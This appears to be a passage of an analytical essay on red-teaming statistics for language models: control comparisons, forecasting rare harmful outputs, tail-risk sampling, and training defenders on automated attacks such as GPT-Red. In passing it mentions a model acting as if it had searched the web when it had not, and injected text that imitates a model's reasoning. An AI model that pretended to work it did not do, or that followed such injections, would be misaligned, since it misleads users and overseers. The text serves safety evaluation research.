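Many security researchers would object that a reproduced success matters whether it came from training, search or luck, and for several decisions they are right. If an attack makes an agent send private files to a stranger, the developer should fix the flaw whatever the control scored. One success refutes a claim that the model can't produce some output, and it may justify delaying a release if a single such output could be catastrophic. Someone estimating the threat from a particular attacker needs the total success rate at that attacker's budget, without subtracting the control's rate. Even Chouldechova and colleagues, who dispute many comparisons of success rates, accept that red teaming can help identify vulnerabilities.

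Kaur's calculations support part of this objection. If a procedure reports a false success with probability *ε*, a reproduced success raises the odds that the model can produce the output by a factor of 1/*ε*, or 100 when *ε* is 1%. Finding no success hardly changes those odds, however many prompts the tester sends, because a rare output would probably not appear even if the model could produce it.

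A single success is much weaker evidence about how often the model misbehaves. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and a tester sends 520 independent prompts. One harmful answer is then 2.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, since about five would be expected at the higher rate. No harmful answers would be stronger evidence for the lower rate, at 3.8 bits. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer is 0.63 bits of evidence for the higher rate, and a clean result is 0.38 bits of evidence for the lower one.

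The controls still help a developer decide how urgent a flaw is. If plain requests expose it, ordinary users may already be running into it. If only an expensively trained attacker finds it, fewer people can discover it independently, although anyone can copy a working prompt once it leaks. The objection fails for decisions that depend on a comparison, such as which of two models to deploy or whether attack training was worth the cost.

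An attack's success rate is also a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with those they measured after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions based on prompts selected because they had caused misbehaviour before were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both figures cover only prohibited content, the one area where OpenAI had such prompts.

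The simulation predicts rates less reliably. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same only where rates changed substantially. A million simulated conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, which is why Williams and colleagues still recommend other tests for rare and severe failures.

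### Base rates too low to observe

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 plain requests, its base rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57% (the upper 95% limit), or 5,700 per million similar requests. An attack can show that rarer failures exist, but not how likely they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimised attacks can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can also search in the wrong place and miss failures that do occur.

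Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a small sample of queries instead. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here *ψ_n* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and *a* is negative. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by the same factor. An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow:

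| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 1.8 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, one of three the theory allows, and check that assumption against data.

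They tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. To save computation, in the main experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is much lower than the probability of getting some harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

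The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler one 72%, which matters because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

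These queries came from a model not trained to attack, so the method can extrapolate an untuned attacker's results to more queries than a tester can run. It assumes that future queries resemble the sampled ones, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it on attackers that adapt to the target's answers. Each forecast also relies on ten scores, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate.

Sampling the same request thousands of times reveals another kind of rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 plain StrongREJECT requests to five models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0.

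| Target | Harmful answer to one greedy try (%) | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The last column depends heavily on the judge, because false positives build up over 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues used a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that kind of judge unreliable.

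Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also tried importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more willing to comply, sample from this altered model and then correct for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The judge's verdict *h* is 1 for a harmful answer *x_i* and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the target to give an answer, the method multiplies that answer's verdict by 1/1000. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, but it requires access to the target's weights.

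The estimates also show how much a base rate depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rephrasing. Luck may have inflated the 28%, since it is the highest of 25 estimates, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rephrasings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A tester who uses only one wording of the plain request may credit an attacker with gains that any user could get by rewording it. Averaging the control over several ordinary phrasings would avoid this.

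Some searches can estimate how rare their findings are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search to study excessively long and repetitive answers. The search starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, and generates similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, the prompts left after three rounds represent about one in a thousand of the original distribution. The prompts are token sequences built from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities allow comparisons between models but don't predict how often real users will see the behaviour.

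### What the attacks are worth as training data

A developer may want attacks mainly to train the next model to resist them. The added value of the attacks is then how much more robust that model becomes than the same model trained on an untuned attacker's output.

Wallace and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind while developing GPT-Red. They trained a small GPT-5-series model to resist three attackers: a frozen prompted model, a frozen model that could query the defender and refine its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender (self-play). They measured robustness to direct prompt injection on evaluations held out from training. The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The paper plots the results but does not give the numbers.

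The frozen attacker with query access is the closest control because it could also adapt its attacks to the defender, so self-play's advantage over it comes mostly from updating the attacker's weights. But those updates took computation that the frozen attacker could have used for more attempts, and the paper doesn't report whether the team equalised the total. The comparison also can't separate the attacker's skill from the benefit of facing an opponent that keeps changing. Training another defender against a frozen copy of the finished self-play attacker would help to separate them.

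OpenAI later used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Resistance to one family of attacks, in which injected text imitates the target's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so this increase doesn't measure what the attacks contributed. GPT-Red's own success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in a held-out exercise. By Kaur's argument, that is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks could resist GPT-Red and still be vulnerable to other attackers. A more convincing test would use attacks from a source not used in training.

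Hardy and colleagues tried the same idea on a small scale with ASTPrompter. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of continuations to prefer an untuned model's text over the trained attacker's. They then attacked both the original and the fine-tuned GPT-2 with their TinyLlama attacker, using two sets of starting prompts.

| Starting prompts | Text scored | Original GPT-2 | Hardened GPT-2 | Reduction (%) |
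|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | GPT-2's text | 0.082 | 0.046 | 44 |
| First set | Whole conversation | 0.239 | 0.204 | 15 |
| Second set | GPT-2's text | 0.160 | 0.076 | 53 |
| Second set | Whole conversation | 0.494 | 0.436 | 12 |

The scores are average probabilities that the text is unsafe. Hardy and colleagues report an average reduction of 45%, which roughly matches the drop for GPT-2's own text. The score for the whole conversation fell much less because it includes the attacker's words, which hardening GPT-2 could influence only indirectly.

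The experiment, which the paper describes as preliminary, has no control for the source of the attacks. GPT-2 might have improved as much if the rejected examples had come from RealToxicityPrompts or from an untuned attacker's few successes. Some of the benefit may also come from the preferred examples, which taught GPT-2 to imitate another model's mostly harmless writing.
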